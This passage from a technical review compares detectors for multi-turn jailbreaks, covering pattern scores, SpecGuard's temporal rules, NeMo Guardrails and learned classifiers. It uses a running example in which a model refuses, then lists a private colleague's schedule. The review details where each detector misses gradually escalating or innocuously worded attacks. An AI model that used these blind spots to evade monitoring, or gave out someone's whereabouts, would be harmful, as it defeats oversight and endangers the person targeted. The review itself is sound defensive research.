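The settings may also have been tuned and tested on the same data, which would make the reported figures somewhat optimistic. Corll describes choosing the settings on one part of the data and testing once on a separate fifth of it. However, the tuning results and the final results both cover 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, which is the size of the whole collection.

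Of the 54 missed attacks, 39 used only phrases from one of the 0.3 categories and didn't use them often enough. At that weight, at least eight-ninths of the messages have to match before the score reaches 0.7, so in a four-message conversation all four must match. The other 15 opened with harmless messages, which lowered the persistence term, and then escalated. The collection contained 100 attacks of this type, so the formula missed 15% of them, compared with 8% of the other attacks.

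The false positives came from role-play, creative writing with authority figures, and ordinary discussion of what AI models can do. Corll blames the patterns rather than the formula, and more specific patterns would help. But the formula makes the problem worse, because people who enjoy role-play tend to continue it for many messages, and the persistence term raises their score for doing so.

The test also included 60 harmless conversations, each with one suspicious message among three or four ordinary ones, and the filter flagged none of them. That result is less reassuring for live use, where the filter starts scoring each conversation at the second user message. One match in the 0.5 category at that point gives 0.5 + 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.725, which is enough to block, whereas the same match in a four-message conversation gives only 0.61.

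### The jump in recall near 0.4

Corll also measured how the results change with the persistence factor ρ:

| ρ | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 77.4% | 1.11% |
| 0.400 | 89.8% | 1.19% |
| 0.450 | 90.8% | 1.20% |
| 0.500 | 91.8% | 1.28% |
| 0.600 | 95.9% | 1.51% |

Between the first two rows, recall rises by 12.4 percentage points and false positives barely change. Corll calls this a phase transition and explains that a conversation scores 0.3 + ρ if every message matches the same 0.3 category. That score is 0.675 when ρ is 0.375 and reaches the 0.700 threshold when ρ is 0.400, so about 73 attacks are caught together.

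The jump in recall comes from the test set as much as from the formula. It is so sharp because many of the synthetic attacks have exactly the same score. Scores in real conversations would probably vary more, so recall would rise more smoothly. Changing the category weights or the alarm threshold also moves the jump, so the default of 0.45 is safe only with the other defaults.

### Zero recall on SafeMTData

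Corll's filter caught no attacks in two outside datasets, SafeMTData and hh-rlhf. SafeMTData is a set of multi-turn attacks that escalate gradually, and hh-rlhf is a set of conversations from Anthropic in which some users try to manipulate the model. The weighted average also had 0% recall on both datasets, and Corll left them out of the headline figures.

The users word their requests innocuously, so no pattern matches. Every turn scores 0, so the peak, persistence, diversity and escalation terms are also 0. Only the repetition bonus could raise an alarm, because it doesn't use the patterns. In the running example, none of the six questions about the colleague contains a phrase from the four categories, so the filter would also pass all of them. Corll concludes that following the direction of a topic requires a language model that can judge meaning.

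This is a severe limitation for anyone mainly worried about gradual escalation, but it comes more from how the turns are scored than from adding up the scores. Yan and colleagues' detector also uses CUSUM but gets its scores from a learned model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.915 on SafeMTData. Rules can also work without set phrases, and Li and colleagues designed theirs around facts such as whether the user has set a harmful objective and whether the reply gives procedural detail. A pattern-based formula is still useful as a first check against users who recycle familiar jailbreak phrases, because it takes little compute.

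### A formula that adds up other signals

Mishra and colleagues tested a fixed formula that doesn't depend on suspicious phrases. It combines three signals, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals

Drift is how far the conversation has moved from its opening, measured by the cosine between embeddings. The third signal rises when the model refuses less often than it did a few turns earlier. Disclosure measures how much of a profile of a person or organisation the model's replies have filled in. For a person, the profile has six entries: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. The formula squares the share of entries filled in, so three of the six count for 0.25 and five for 0.69. It also gives more weight to sensitive facts. The formula needs a small embedding model and a program that recognises names, but no large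 language model.

The formula performed poorly in tests, although disclosure seems well suited to the running example, where the harm comes from combining facts about one person. On eight-turn conversations paired with harmless twins on the same topics, its AUROC was 0.598, and a threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. AUROC varied widely by type of attack. It was 0.985 for requests split into fragments and 1.000 for gradual pressure on the model, but only 0.159 for gathering facts about a person. A score that far below 0.5 means the formula usually rated the harmless conversation as riskier than the harmful one.

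The benchmark's design explains much of the reversal. In its harmless twins, the user asks about public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the replies are full of names and places. The harmful conversations are about invented people, and their replies contain fewer recognisable names. The formula therefore counted more disclosure in a biography of Curie than in a profile of somebody's target. Different twins would have produced a better score, but people do ask chatbots about famous scientists, so a live filter would have the same problem.

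Changing the weights helped only partly. On a later version of the benchmark with five types of attack, the default weights gave an AUROC of 0.523. Mishra and colleagues searched for better weights and raised it to 0.784 by putting 95% of the weight on falling refusals, 5% on disclosure and none on drift. A formula with those weights relies almost entirely on one signal, and it would provide little evidence of escalation when the model never refuses in the first place.

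## Writing policy rules over the order of turns

In the running example, the model declines a question at turn 4 and answers it at turn 5. A total risk score doesn't show which event came first. A rule can specify the order, for instance by raising an alarm if the model refuses a request and then gives detailed help when the user asks again.

Engineers have long used rules about the order of events to check software, robots and business processes. For example, a shop might require payment to clear before a product ships. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) applied this approach to language models that act as agents. Li and colleagues' SpecGuard applies it to multi-turn jailbreaks.

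### Propositions, traces and two operators

An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false of a single turn, such as "the reply is an effective refusal". A finite trace w = A₁A₂…Aₙ lists the turns in order, where Aₜ is the set of propositions that hold at turn t. Once a program has converted a conversation into a trace, it can check the rules without going back to the text.

Rules combine propositions with ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not), and with two operators from linear temporal logic:

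- F p, read "eventually p", holds if p is true at the current turn or at some later one.
- X p, read "next p", holds if there is a next turn and p is true there.

The rule F(p ∧ X q) holds if p is true at some turn and q is true at the next turn. If p is "the model refuses" and q is "the model gives detailed help", a conversation with a refusal at turn 4 and help at turn 5 matches the rule, but the reverse order doesn't. The standard form of this logic describes infinite sequences. SpecGuard uses a finite form that covers only the turns that have already happened, so an alarm never depends on assumptions about what the user will do later.

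*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, describes a similar monitor called TemporalGuard, whose rules look backwards from the current turn. The survey also notes that plain logic of this kind has no arithmetic, so it can't express a rate over a rolling window. For the same reason, running totals such as CUSUM would need a richer rule language or a separate formula.

### From a written policy to 15 facts

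Suppose a policy says that a model must not give concrete methods to somebody who wants to do harm. If the rule for it used only one proposition, "the reply is harmful help", the rule would add nothing, because the program that sets the proposition would already have to decide whether the reply broke the policy.

Li and colleagues instead split each policy into smaller facts. A fact qualifies only if a program can determine it from the conversation so far and if it records an observation, not a verdict. It must also distinguish at least one pair of similar conversations that differ in safety, and be reusable in different rules. They ended up with 15:

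| About | Propositions |
|---|---|
| The history (2) | The conversation concerns a harmful objective (harm context); an earlier turn established the objective that the user returns to |
| The user's message (6) | States or pursues a harmful objective; asks for actionable steps; uses an evasion tactic; asks to continue or reuse earlier content; becomes more specific or committed; refers to an earlier objective |
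| The reply (7) | Has substantive content; gives procedural detail; names a specific method; enables action; gives harmful content about a particular target; helps partially; effectively refuses |

The distinction between an observation and a verdict is not always clear. Li and colleagues exclude the proposition "harmful delivery" because it is a verdict, yet they accept "harmful action details delivered" as evidence of procedural detail. Deciding whether a user has a harmful objective takes much the same judgement as classifying intent. The rules make it easier to see where that judgement enters, but someone still has to build it into the program.

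### How SpecGuard reads the text

SpecGuard sets the propositions using 52 text matchers rather than a language model. The matchers are fixed patterns and word lists in English and Chinese for things such as numbered steps, quantities, requests for a method, negation and refusal. Each matcher examines up to three neighbouring pieces of text at a time and records any phrase it finds and its location. SpecGuard treats a reply as giving dangerous detail only if the same short stretch of text contains a harmful topic, a sign of a procedure, and a parameter or code.

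Six relation checks then run on these records. They can link a request to continue with an earlier objective only if that objective is still active and belongs to the same family of risks. For example, the program doesn't link a request for the rest of a soup recipe with an earlier question about breaking into an account. A final check discards records that come from negated statements, safety-oriented discussion or objectives that are no longer active. The remaining records determine which propositions hold at that turn, and later messages can't change this result.

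Li and colleagues call SpecGuard training-free, and it has no learned parameters. But people fitted its patterns by hand to conversations from WildChat, prompts and replies from WildGuardMix, and the training part of Shen and colleagues' dataset, and finalized them before testing. Like a trained classifier, the matchers may therefore work less well on subjects and phrasing missing from those sources.

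### The ten rules

Several rules share a condition on the reply, which Li and colleagues define once:

detailed help = substantive content ∧ (procedural detail ∨ specific method ∨ action enablement ∨ targeted content) ∧ ¬effective refusal

Four rules apply to a single turn and six apply to two consecutive turns. An alarm requires a match with at least one of these rules.

| Rule | At one turn | At the next turn |
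|---|---|---|
| 1. Procedure | Harmful objective, request for steps, and a substantive reply with procedural detail and no refusal | – |
| 2. Specific method | Harm context, and a substantive reply that names a method and doesn't refuse | – |
| 3. Enablement | Harmful objective, request for steps, and a substantive reply that enables action or gives targeted content, with no refusal | – |
| 4. Evasion | Harmful objective, evasion tactic and detailed help | – |
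| 5. Continuation | Harmful objective | Request to continue, and detailed help |
| 6. Escalation | Harmful objective | More specific or committed request, and detailed help |
| 7. Refusal bypass | Effective refusal | Request to continue or reference to the objective, and detailed help |
| 8. Partial help | Partial help | Request to continue or a more specific or committed request, and detailed help |
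| 9. Resumed objective | Objective established earlier | Request to continue or reference to the objective, and detailed help |
| 10. Repeated help | Harm context and detailed help | The same again |

The operator X refers only to the next turn. For longer gaps, the rules use the two history propositions, which summarize earlier turns. This keeps the rules short and stops the program from pairing a harmful remark with an unrelated answer much later in the conversation.

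### Stepping through the continuation rule

Written out, rule 5 is

F(harmful objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ detailed help)).

SpecGuard compiles each rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads one turn at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. A single-turn rule needs two states. The automaton for rule 5 has three:

- Start. If the turn contains a harmful objective, the automaton moves to pending.
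- Pending. If the next turn contains a request to continue and detailed help, it moves to alarm. If that turn doesn't complete the pattern but contains a harmful objective again, the automaton stays in pending and counts from the new turn. Otherwise, it returns to start.
- Alarm. It stays here, since later turns can't undo a completed match.

In a second version of the running example, the user adds at turn 4 that they want to catch the colleague when she can't walk away. The table assumes that the matchers count turns 5 and 6 as requests to continue, and the replies to them as detailed help.

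| Turn | Main propositions | Rule 5, aim stated at turn 4 | Rule 5, aim never stated | Rule 7, aim never stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Substantive content | Start | Start | Start |
| 4 | Effective refusal, plus a harmful objective in the second version | Pending | Start | Pending |
| 5 | Continuation, detailed help | **Alarm** | Start | **Alarm** |
| 6 | Continuation, detailed help | Alarm | Start | Alarm |

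Rule 5 raises the alarm at turn 5, the harm-enabling turn, if the user states the aim. Otherwise, the rule's automaton stays in its start state, no matter how detailed the replies become.

### When the user never states a harmful aim

Rules 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 require a harmful objective in the user's message, and rule 9 requires one from an earlier turn. The other four rules can match without one. In the original conversation, rule 7 raises the alarm at turn 5 because the model refused at turn 4 and then complied.

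Rule 7 depends on that refusal, and a more compliant model might answer at turn 4 instead. Rules 2 and 10 could still apply if the program recognised a harm context, which a topic such as privacy can establish. Rule 8 could apply if an earlier reply counted as partial help. But it is unclear whether the matchers would classify questions about a colleague's neighbourhood and habits as a privacy matter. If they did, they would probably classify the party planner's questions the same way.

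Rule 7 would also stop the party planner at turn 5, because she too asks again after a refusal and gets the same answer. Some matchers recognise educational or safety-oriented wording, but none of the 15 propositions records that the user is planning a party. An exception for harmless explanations would be easy to write, but it would also cover the borrowed-book explanation.

The assumption about turn 5 is generous as well. Li and colleagues' evidence for targeted content consists of harmful arguments, false claims and degrading material. A plain list of somebody's evening classes is none of these, and it only loosely fits the other kinds of detail. An operator worried about stalking could add a proposition called "whereabouts", meaning that the reply says where or when an identified private person can be found. The new rule would be

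F(effective refusal ∧ X(continuation ∧ whereabouts)).

This proposition separates similar conversations, as required, because it is false if the model withholds her schedule. But it doesn't distinguish the two users, because both receive the list.

### How much the order of turns adds

Li and colleagues measured the value of the cross-turn rules by running SpecGuard with different sets of rules on the same traces. The propositions stayed the same, so any difference in results comes from the rules. The test sets were the Chinese and English versions of SafeDialBench, a multi-turn safety benchmark with about 3,600 conversations in each language, and 2,834 conversations from SafeMTData. SpecGuard with all ten rules outscored four open guard models on each test set.

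| Test set | F1, four single-turn rules | F1, six cross-turn rules | F1, all ten | Correct alarms added by cross-turn rules | False alarms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.975 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.899 | 0.930 | 0.942 | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.939 | 184 | 5 |

On every set, more than nine in ten of the added alarms were correct. Recall rose by about 1 percentage point on the Chinese set, 9 on the English set and 11 on SafeMTData, whose attacks escalate gradually. In most of the harmful conversations, a single turn already contained enough evidence for an alarm.

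The comparison doesn't isolate the value of memory, because single-turn rule 2 uses the harm context, which can come from earlier turns. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of order, because rule 10 only checks for detailed help in two harm-context turns in a row, and the results don't show how much of the gain comes from that rule. SafeMTData labels a whole attack as harmful even if the model refuses at the end, so an alarm counts as correct even if the reply that triggered it was harmless.

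Alamdari and colleagues tested whether language models could check the order of events on their own. In three simulated environments (truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments), agents had to follow rules about the order of their actions. A language model used as a judge read each log and listed the violations. In their own system, a language model only labelled the events, and a program checked the order. Small models used as labellers did better than much larger models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help, so they probably struggled mainly with the ordering.

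Their system had an advantage because the reference answers came from its own rule checker using perfect labels, so it could only err through labelling mistakes. The largest judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind current models. In a separate test with a simple rule, smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, while the strongest models stayed accurate. A SpecGuard rule covers at most two neighbouring turns, so a strong language model would probably have little trouble with the order of turns in a six-turn chat. A separate rule checker is easier to justify for long sessions with complicated rules.

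### Holding the reply and explaining the alarm

In live use, SpecGuard holds the model's draft reply, works out the propositions for the turn, and tries the next step of all ten automata. If none reaches its alarm state, SpecGuard releases the reply and saves the new states. Otherwise, it withholds the reply and follows the operator's policy, which may be to block the reply, replace it or send it to a person for review. An audit mode runs the same automata over stored conversations.

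When SpecGuard withholds a reply, it doesn't change the saved trace or states. If it blocks the draft at turn 5, the automaton for rule 7 stays in pending, and a second attempt with the same kind of answer sets off the alarm again. But the blocked attempt isn't in the trace, so no rule can depend on it.

The whole check took an average of 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor, without a graphics card or an outside model. That average is the total time divided by the number of turns, with four processes running in parallel, so a single turn would take closer to 55 milliseconds. If the filter needs the complete text first, the application can't show a reply while the model is still writing it, as many chat applications do. Users will probably notice that delay more than the check itself.

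Each match comes with a record that Li and colleagues call a witness. It lists the rule, the turns, the propositions that matched and the text that supports them. For rule 7 in the example, it would point to the refusal at turn 4, the repeated question at turn 5 and the passage listing the colleague's evenings. The witness also contains two digital fingerprints, one of the rule and one of the trace, which reveal any later change to either. Before raising an alarm, SpecGuard repeats the match from this record and rejects the witness if the result differs.

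A moderator handling the party planner's complaint could see which exchange caused the block. If rule 7 kept stopping people like her, the operator could change that rule and rerun the stored traces. A guard model's risk score of 0.8 is little help in identifying the cause or fixing it.

Li and colleagues tested the replay on 5,000 random traces. The rules raised alarms on 995 of them and produced 1,652 witnesses, since one trace can match several rules. Every witness replayed correctly. The traces were random combinations of propositions, not conversations, so the test checks the record-keeping but not whether the alarms were justified.

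### What the proofs cover

Li and colleagues prove that each automaton reaches its alarm state exactly when the trace matches the written rule. They also prove that live and audit modes give the same result on the same conversation, so an operator can rule out faults such as an alarm that appears live but not in the audit. Two conversations with the same opening are also proven to get the same trace for that opening, and later turns can't cancel an alarm.

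All of this applies only after the program has set the propositions. If the matchers miss the refusal at turn 4, rule 7 never leaves its start state, even though the proofs still hold. If they mistake a harmless recipe for harmful procedural detail, the false alarm still comes with a valid witness. Li and colleagues state this limit. Their detection results show that the matchers and rules work well together on three test sets, but they don't show how accurately the program sets each proposition.

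Alamdari and colleagues' proof also assumes a perfect labeller, one that never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. Their labeller is a language model, which should handle unusual wording better than fixed patterns but costs more to run and may be less consistent.

Agents' tool calls are easier to label than chat, because software records each call in a fixed format. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes several systems that apply rules to agents' actions, including Agent-C and AgentSpec. Success by these systems would be weak evidence of how well a program can recognise a harmful objective in ordinary conversation.

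### Programmable dialogue rails

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from NVIDIA, also lets an operator write rules about the order of messages. The operator writes these rules, called dialogue rails, in a language called Colang. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* defines a flow as a sequence of user and bot messages, such as a greeting followed by a greeting in return. A language model assigns each user message a short standard description, such as "ask about capabilities", guided by example phrases from the operator. If a flow matches that description, it determines what happens next. Otherwise, the library prompts the language model for the next step.

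An operator could write a flow in which the user twice asks for someone's schedule and the bot declines each time. This resembles rule 7, but SpecGuard's rules describe forbidden patterns and allow everything else, whereas flows mostly describe what the bot should do. Flows also differ in relying on a language model to interpret each message, so they combine written rules with learned judgement. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a question with no matching flow took three model calls and 1.79 seconds, which included writing the answer.

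The library now has two engines. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, LLMRails runs dialogue rails and keeps the state of the conversation from turn to turn, while IORails, the faster engine, is stateless and checks only inputs, outputs and tool calls. The recommended setup chooses IORails automatically when the configuration uses only features that IORails supports. Adding a dialogue rail switches the setup to LLMRails, which the operator can also select directly. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list 0.24.1 as the current version. Since 0.24.0, a rail's action can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a message, so an operator could connect a separate escalation detector as a custom action. That would also require LLMRails, because IORails doesn't run custom actions.

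## Training a classifier to follow a conversation

Li and colleagues chose SpecGuard's 15 facts and ten rules by hand, so an attack that fits none of the rules gets through. A learned classifier instead learns its criteria from labelled conversations. The most direct design has a language model reread the whole conversation at every turn, as TurnGate does, but each check takes more computation as the conversation grows. Other detectors reduce the computation by carrying forward a condensed version of the history. Condensing always loses some information, and which information is lost largely determines which conversations a detector can tell apart.

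### A recurrent memory in DeepContext

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector built by Highflame, a company that sells AI security products. It reads each user message once and then keeps only a memory, a list of numbers whose length stays the same however long the conversation gets. At turn t it works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, converts the new user message into an embedding eₜ of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words that are typical of jailbreaks.
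2. A gated recurrent unit, a type of network for sequences, combines eₜ with the old memory hₜ₋₁ to produce the new memory hₜ.
3. A classifier reads hₜ and eₜ together and outputs the probability that the conversation is harmful.

The second step uses four equations:

zₜ = σ(W_z eₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)  (update gate)

rₜ = σ(W_r eₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)  (reset gate)

h̃ₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)  (candidate memory)

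hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ  (new memory)

Training determines every W, U and b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The reset gate controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the new message. The update gate then controls how far the memory moves towards the candidate. If one entry of the memory is 0.5, the candidate is 0.9 and the update gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. CUSUM also lets old risk fade, but it subtracts the same k at every turn. With gates, the rate of forgetting depends on the message, so a thank-you can leave the memory almost unchanged while a return to an earlier topic can rewrite much of it.

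Because of this blending, even a blatantly harmful message moves the memory only a quarter of the way when the update gate is 0.25. Albrethsen and colleagues therefore attach eₜ unchanged to the final classifier's input, so that the current turn can bypass the memory. DeepContext had an F1 of 0.98 on JailbreakBench, a set of single harmful and harmless requests with no history. This score is consistent with the bypass working as intended, but they didn't test a version without it.

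The training data consists of 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. The public datasets that Albrethsen and colleagues list account for 39% of the conversations, and the rest are proprietary. During training, the penalty for each example is multiplied by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. An example with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its usual penalty, so harder examples have more influence on training.

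The test set has 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 0.84 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 0.67 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 0.67 | 125 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 0.51 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 84% | 0.51 | 64 ms |

These figures imply about 28 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Albrethsen and colleagues trace some to harmless chats in which the model calls software functions. A turn takes 19 milliseconds on both a large data-centre graphics card and a much smaller one, and 474 milliseconds without a graphics card.

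The comparison doesn't show how much the memory contributes, because Albrethsen and colleagues never ran the same encoder without it. DeepContext also had two advantages unrelated to following intent. A third of the attacks came from two collections that had also supplied training data, although the individual conversations were new. The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven turns against four for the harmless conversations, and a recurrent network can easily learn to count turns.

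In the running example, DeepContext would miss the refusal at turn 4 because its encoder receives only the user's messages. It would have to infer the refusal from the fact that the user asks again.

### Attention over message vectors

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, by Hu, Salih and colleagues at Zscaler (2026), keeps more of the conversation. Zscaler also sells security products. The detector uses attention, the operation at the core of modern language models. Attention compares every item in a sequence with every other, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the items.

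The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Suppose a conversation has 24 messages of 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Processed as one text, that is 6,144 tokens and about 38 million comparisons in each layer of the network. Processing each message separately takes only 1.6 million, but then nothing connects the messages. Hu and colleagues restore the connection in a second stage:

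1. An encoder converts each message separately into one summary vector and also keeps a vector for every token.
2. A conversation module applies attention to the summary vectors, together with markers for each message's position and whether the user or the model wrote it. This step can register that a user has returned to a topic the model refused earlier.
3. The same module then applies attention from the summaries back to the individual tokens, so that a telling phrase can count even if the summary blurred it.
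4. A final weighted average over the messages gives the conversation's score.

The second and third steps add only about 154,000 comparisons per layer, but the detector cuts off each message after 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 messages, or 12 turns.

On 14,038 test conversations, the detector had a recall of 92.1%, a false-positive rate of 2.8% and an F1 of 0.9394. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model that Anthropic has since replaced, had an F1 of 0.869. It had no training on these kinds of conversation, so the result says more about the value of specialised training than about the architecture. Hu and colleagues' own ablations, in which they remove one part at a time, say more about the architecture:

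| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 |
| Attention between messages only | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.980 |
| Attention to tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.967 |
| Plain average of message vectors | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.960 |

The plain average ignores the order of the messages, yet it caught three-quarters of the attacks. Relating the messages to one another accounts for most of the remaining gain in recall. Going back to the tokens mainly prevents false alarms, probably because ordinary step-by-step instruction is structured much like an attack and differs only in wording. Adding layers mattered less. AUROC ranged from 0.977 with one layer to 0.987 with four, and three layers did slightly worse than two. Hu and colleagues compared these depths on the test conversations themselves, which may slightly overstate the four-layer version's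 performance.

They also found that the detector gives up to 16 times as much weight to late messages in attacks as in harmless conversations, and suggest that it has learned to detect escalation. Conversation length could explain part of the difference, since a short harmless conversation has no twenty-first message to weight.

The detector removes the model's latest reply before classifying the conversation. At turn 5 of the running example, it would therefore give the same score whether the reply listed the colleague's evening classes or withheld them. Training conversations are labeled as jailbreaks if any reply contains harmful content, including the removed one, so part of the detector's task is to predict what the model will write.

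### Three signals of where a conversation is heading

A third design measures a few properties of each turn and trains a small network on the measurements. Mishra and colleagues train theirs on the three signals from their fixed formula.

Semantic drift is 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ), where e₀ is the embedding of the user's opening aim and eₜ is the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t. In the running example, the user who means harm asks about the same woman throughout, so drift would probably stay low. The party planner brings in a restaurant and a guest list, so that conversation would probably drift further.

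Accumulated sensitive information is a sum over everyone and everything the replies have described:

S₂ = Σ w f(a) / Σ w_max

For each person or organisation, a is the share of the profile that the replies have filled in, f(a) is a², w is the total sensitivity of the disclosed facts, and w_max is the value of w for a full profile. Each fact adds 0.05 to w if the operator classes it as public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. If the colleague's name, employer and role are public, her location and schedule are confidential, and her contact details are restricted, then w_max is 0.90. Once the replies have disclosed everything except her role and contact details, w is 0.50, a is 4/6, f(a) is about 0.44, and S₂ is 0.50 × 0.44 / 0.90, or about 0.25.

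If the replies also name one of the colleague's friends, the friend's almost empty profile adds another 0.90 to the denominator and S₂ falls to 0.12, even though the colleague is no safer. An operator worried about stalking would do better to track the highest score for any one person.

Falling refusal is the slope, with its sign reversed, of a straight line fitted to the model's refusals over about the last six turns. Each turn counts as 1 if the reply contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the model refuses only at turn 4, so the sequence up to turn 5 is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The slope is 0.1, so the signal shows refusals becoming more common at turn 5, even though the model complies there. SpecGuard's rule 7 handles this case better because it needs only one refusal followed by one detailed answer.

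Mishra and colleagues detect refusals with a word list, which agreed with Llama Guard 3's labels on only 11.5% of 200 samples. Some disagreement is inevitable because Llama Guard labels harm and the word list detects reluctance, but a trained refusal classifier would be a safer choice.

### CRA-Net and the limits of a weighted sum

Drift, like disclosure, failed on the harmless conversations about famous scientists, which helped keep the fixed formula's AUROC down to about 0.60. Drift alone ranked every harmless conversation about a public figure above every harmful one about a private target. A weighted sum with positive weights can't correct a signal that scores harmful conversations higher than harmless ones for one type of attack but lower for another. It also can't give a small rise in drift more weight when disclosure is rising at the same time.

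CRA-Net replaces the sum with a small gated recurrent unit of about 52,000 parameters. At each turn it receives eight numbers: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned names, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from any existing per-turn filter. In training, every turn gets the label of the whole conversation, with later turns weighted more heavily. The network runs in a fraction of a millisecond, but computing the signals on an ordinary processor took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and over 400 in a 32-turn conversation.

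A network this flexible can also learn shortcuts. Mishra and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training. They attach a second small network that tries to guess a nuisance property, such as the conversation's length, from CRA-Net's memory. Training improves the guesser as usual but reverses its correction signal before passing it on to CRA-Net, which pushes CRA-Net towards a memory from which nobody could guess the length. A second guesser does the same for the type of attack. With reversal applied to both, the training objective is

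L = L_risk + λ L_length + λ_type L_type,

where L_risk is the ordinary classification error and the two λ values set how hard each guesser pushes.

The table compares versions on the original benchmark and on the reworded one, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of every template sentence. The last column uses a threshold chosen to give 90% recall on separate conversations.

| Scorer | AUROC, original | AUROC, reworded | False-positive rate, reworded |
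|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| Simple network, highest value of each input | 0.787 | 0.799 | 71.7% |
| CRA-Net, no guessers | 0.881 | 0.931 | 24.2% |
| CRA-Net, length guesser | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net, both guessers | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |

Learning from the sequence of turns helps more than learning the weights alone. The simple network, which discards timing, had an AUROC of 0.159 on the original benchmark's conversations used to gather facts about a person. CRA-Net with the length guesser scored 1.000 on the same conversations.

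The case for adversarial training is weaker. Mishra and colleagues recommend the version with both guessers because its AUROC was the same after rewording, while the version with only the length guesser lost 0.16. But the version with no guessers did about as well on the reworded set. Its false-positive rate was higher, but only by eight false alarms in 120 harmless conversations (29 against 21). Every conversation in both benchmarks has eight user turns, so length gives the classifier no shortcut for the length guesser to remove. The length guesser's large gain on one set and large loss on the other may be mostly variation between training runs.

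### The shape of a conversation's path

Ozmen and Majumdar drop the content altogether and keep only the geometry of a conversation's path through embedding space. Their measurements include:

- path length, the sum of the distances between consecutive messages
- displacement, the distance from the first message to the last
- directness, displacement divided by path length, so that a path of length 5 that ends 2 units from its start scores 0.4
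- circularity, how much the distance from the path's centre varies
- the longest run of messages over which one coordinate keeps falling or stays level

The AUROC of these features fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when every conversation had the same number of turns. Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that conversation length accounted for about 95% of the original separation between successful and failed attacks. This estimate is rough because it assumes normally distributed features and compares two different sets of conversations.

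Two findings are more reliable. An embedding based on simple word counts did as well as one from a large embedding model, so this kind of monitor needs very little compute. Some of the signal also appears early, since the first two turns alone gave an AUROC of 0.61. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49 on the first four turns, but the comparison is unfair because the task was to predict which attacks would succeed. Llama Guard is designed to recognise harmful content, and an attack that fails can contain as much of it as one that succeeds.

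The signal is weak even for predicting whether an attack succeeds. Among the conversations of equal length, 22% of the attacks succeeded, and the classifier was right about 30% of the time when it predicted success. At best, such a score could make another filter slightly stricter. The classifier also has no obvious way to separate the running example's two users, because their nearly identical questions would produce nearly identical paths.

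### Keeping only the user's messages

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) condenses the text itself. It deletes the model's replies and lists the user's messages, and a guard model reads the list as a single message. For the running example, the input would be six short lines. They would still include the borrowed book or the table for twenty, but the guard model couldn't see whether the chatbot gave out the schedule.

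Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 long conversations, using lists formatted as lines starting with hyphens, numbered lines, or lines of Python code. The lists averaged roughly 175 to 290 tokens, compared with more than 3,000 for the whole conversation. The table shows recall on SafeDialBench.

| Guard model | Whole conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
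| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim's headline result is Qwen3Guard's 93.8% recall with hyphens. This is less convincing because replacing the hyphens with numbers cut recall to 33.6%, even though the messages were the same. Kim also reports no false-positive rate on this benchmark, and a guard model that flags nearly everything would also have high recall. On a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard caught 98% of the attacks in every format, with one or two false alarms. That is a good result, but the same model caught at most a quarter of the attacks on SafeDialBench.

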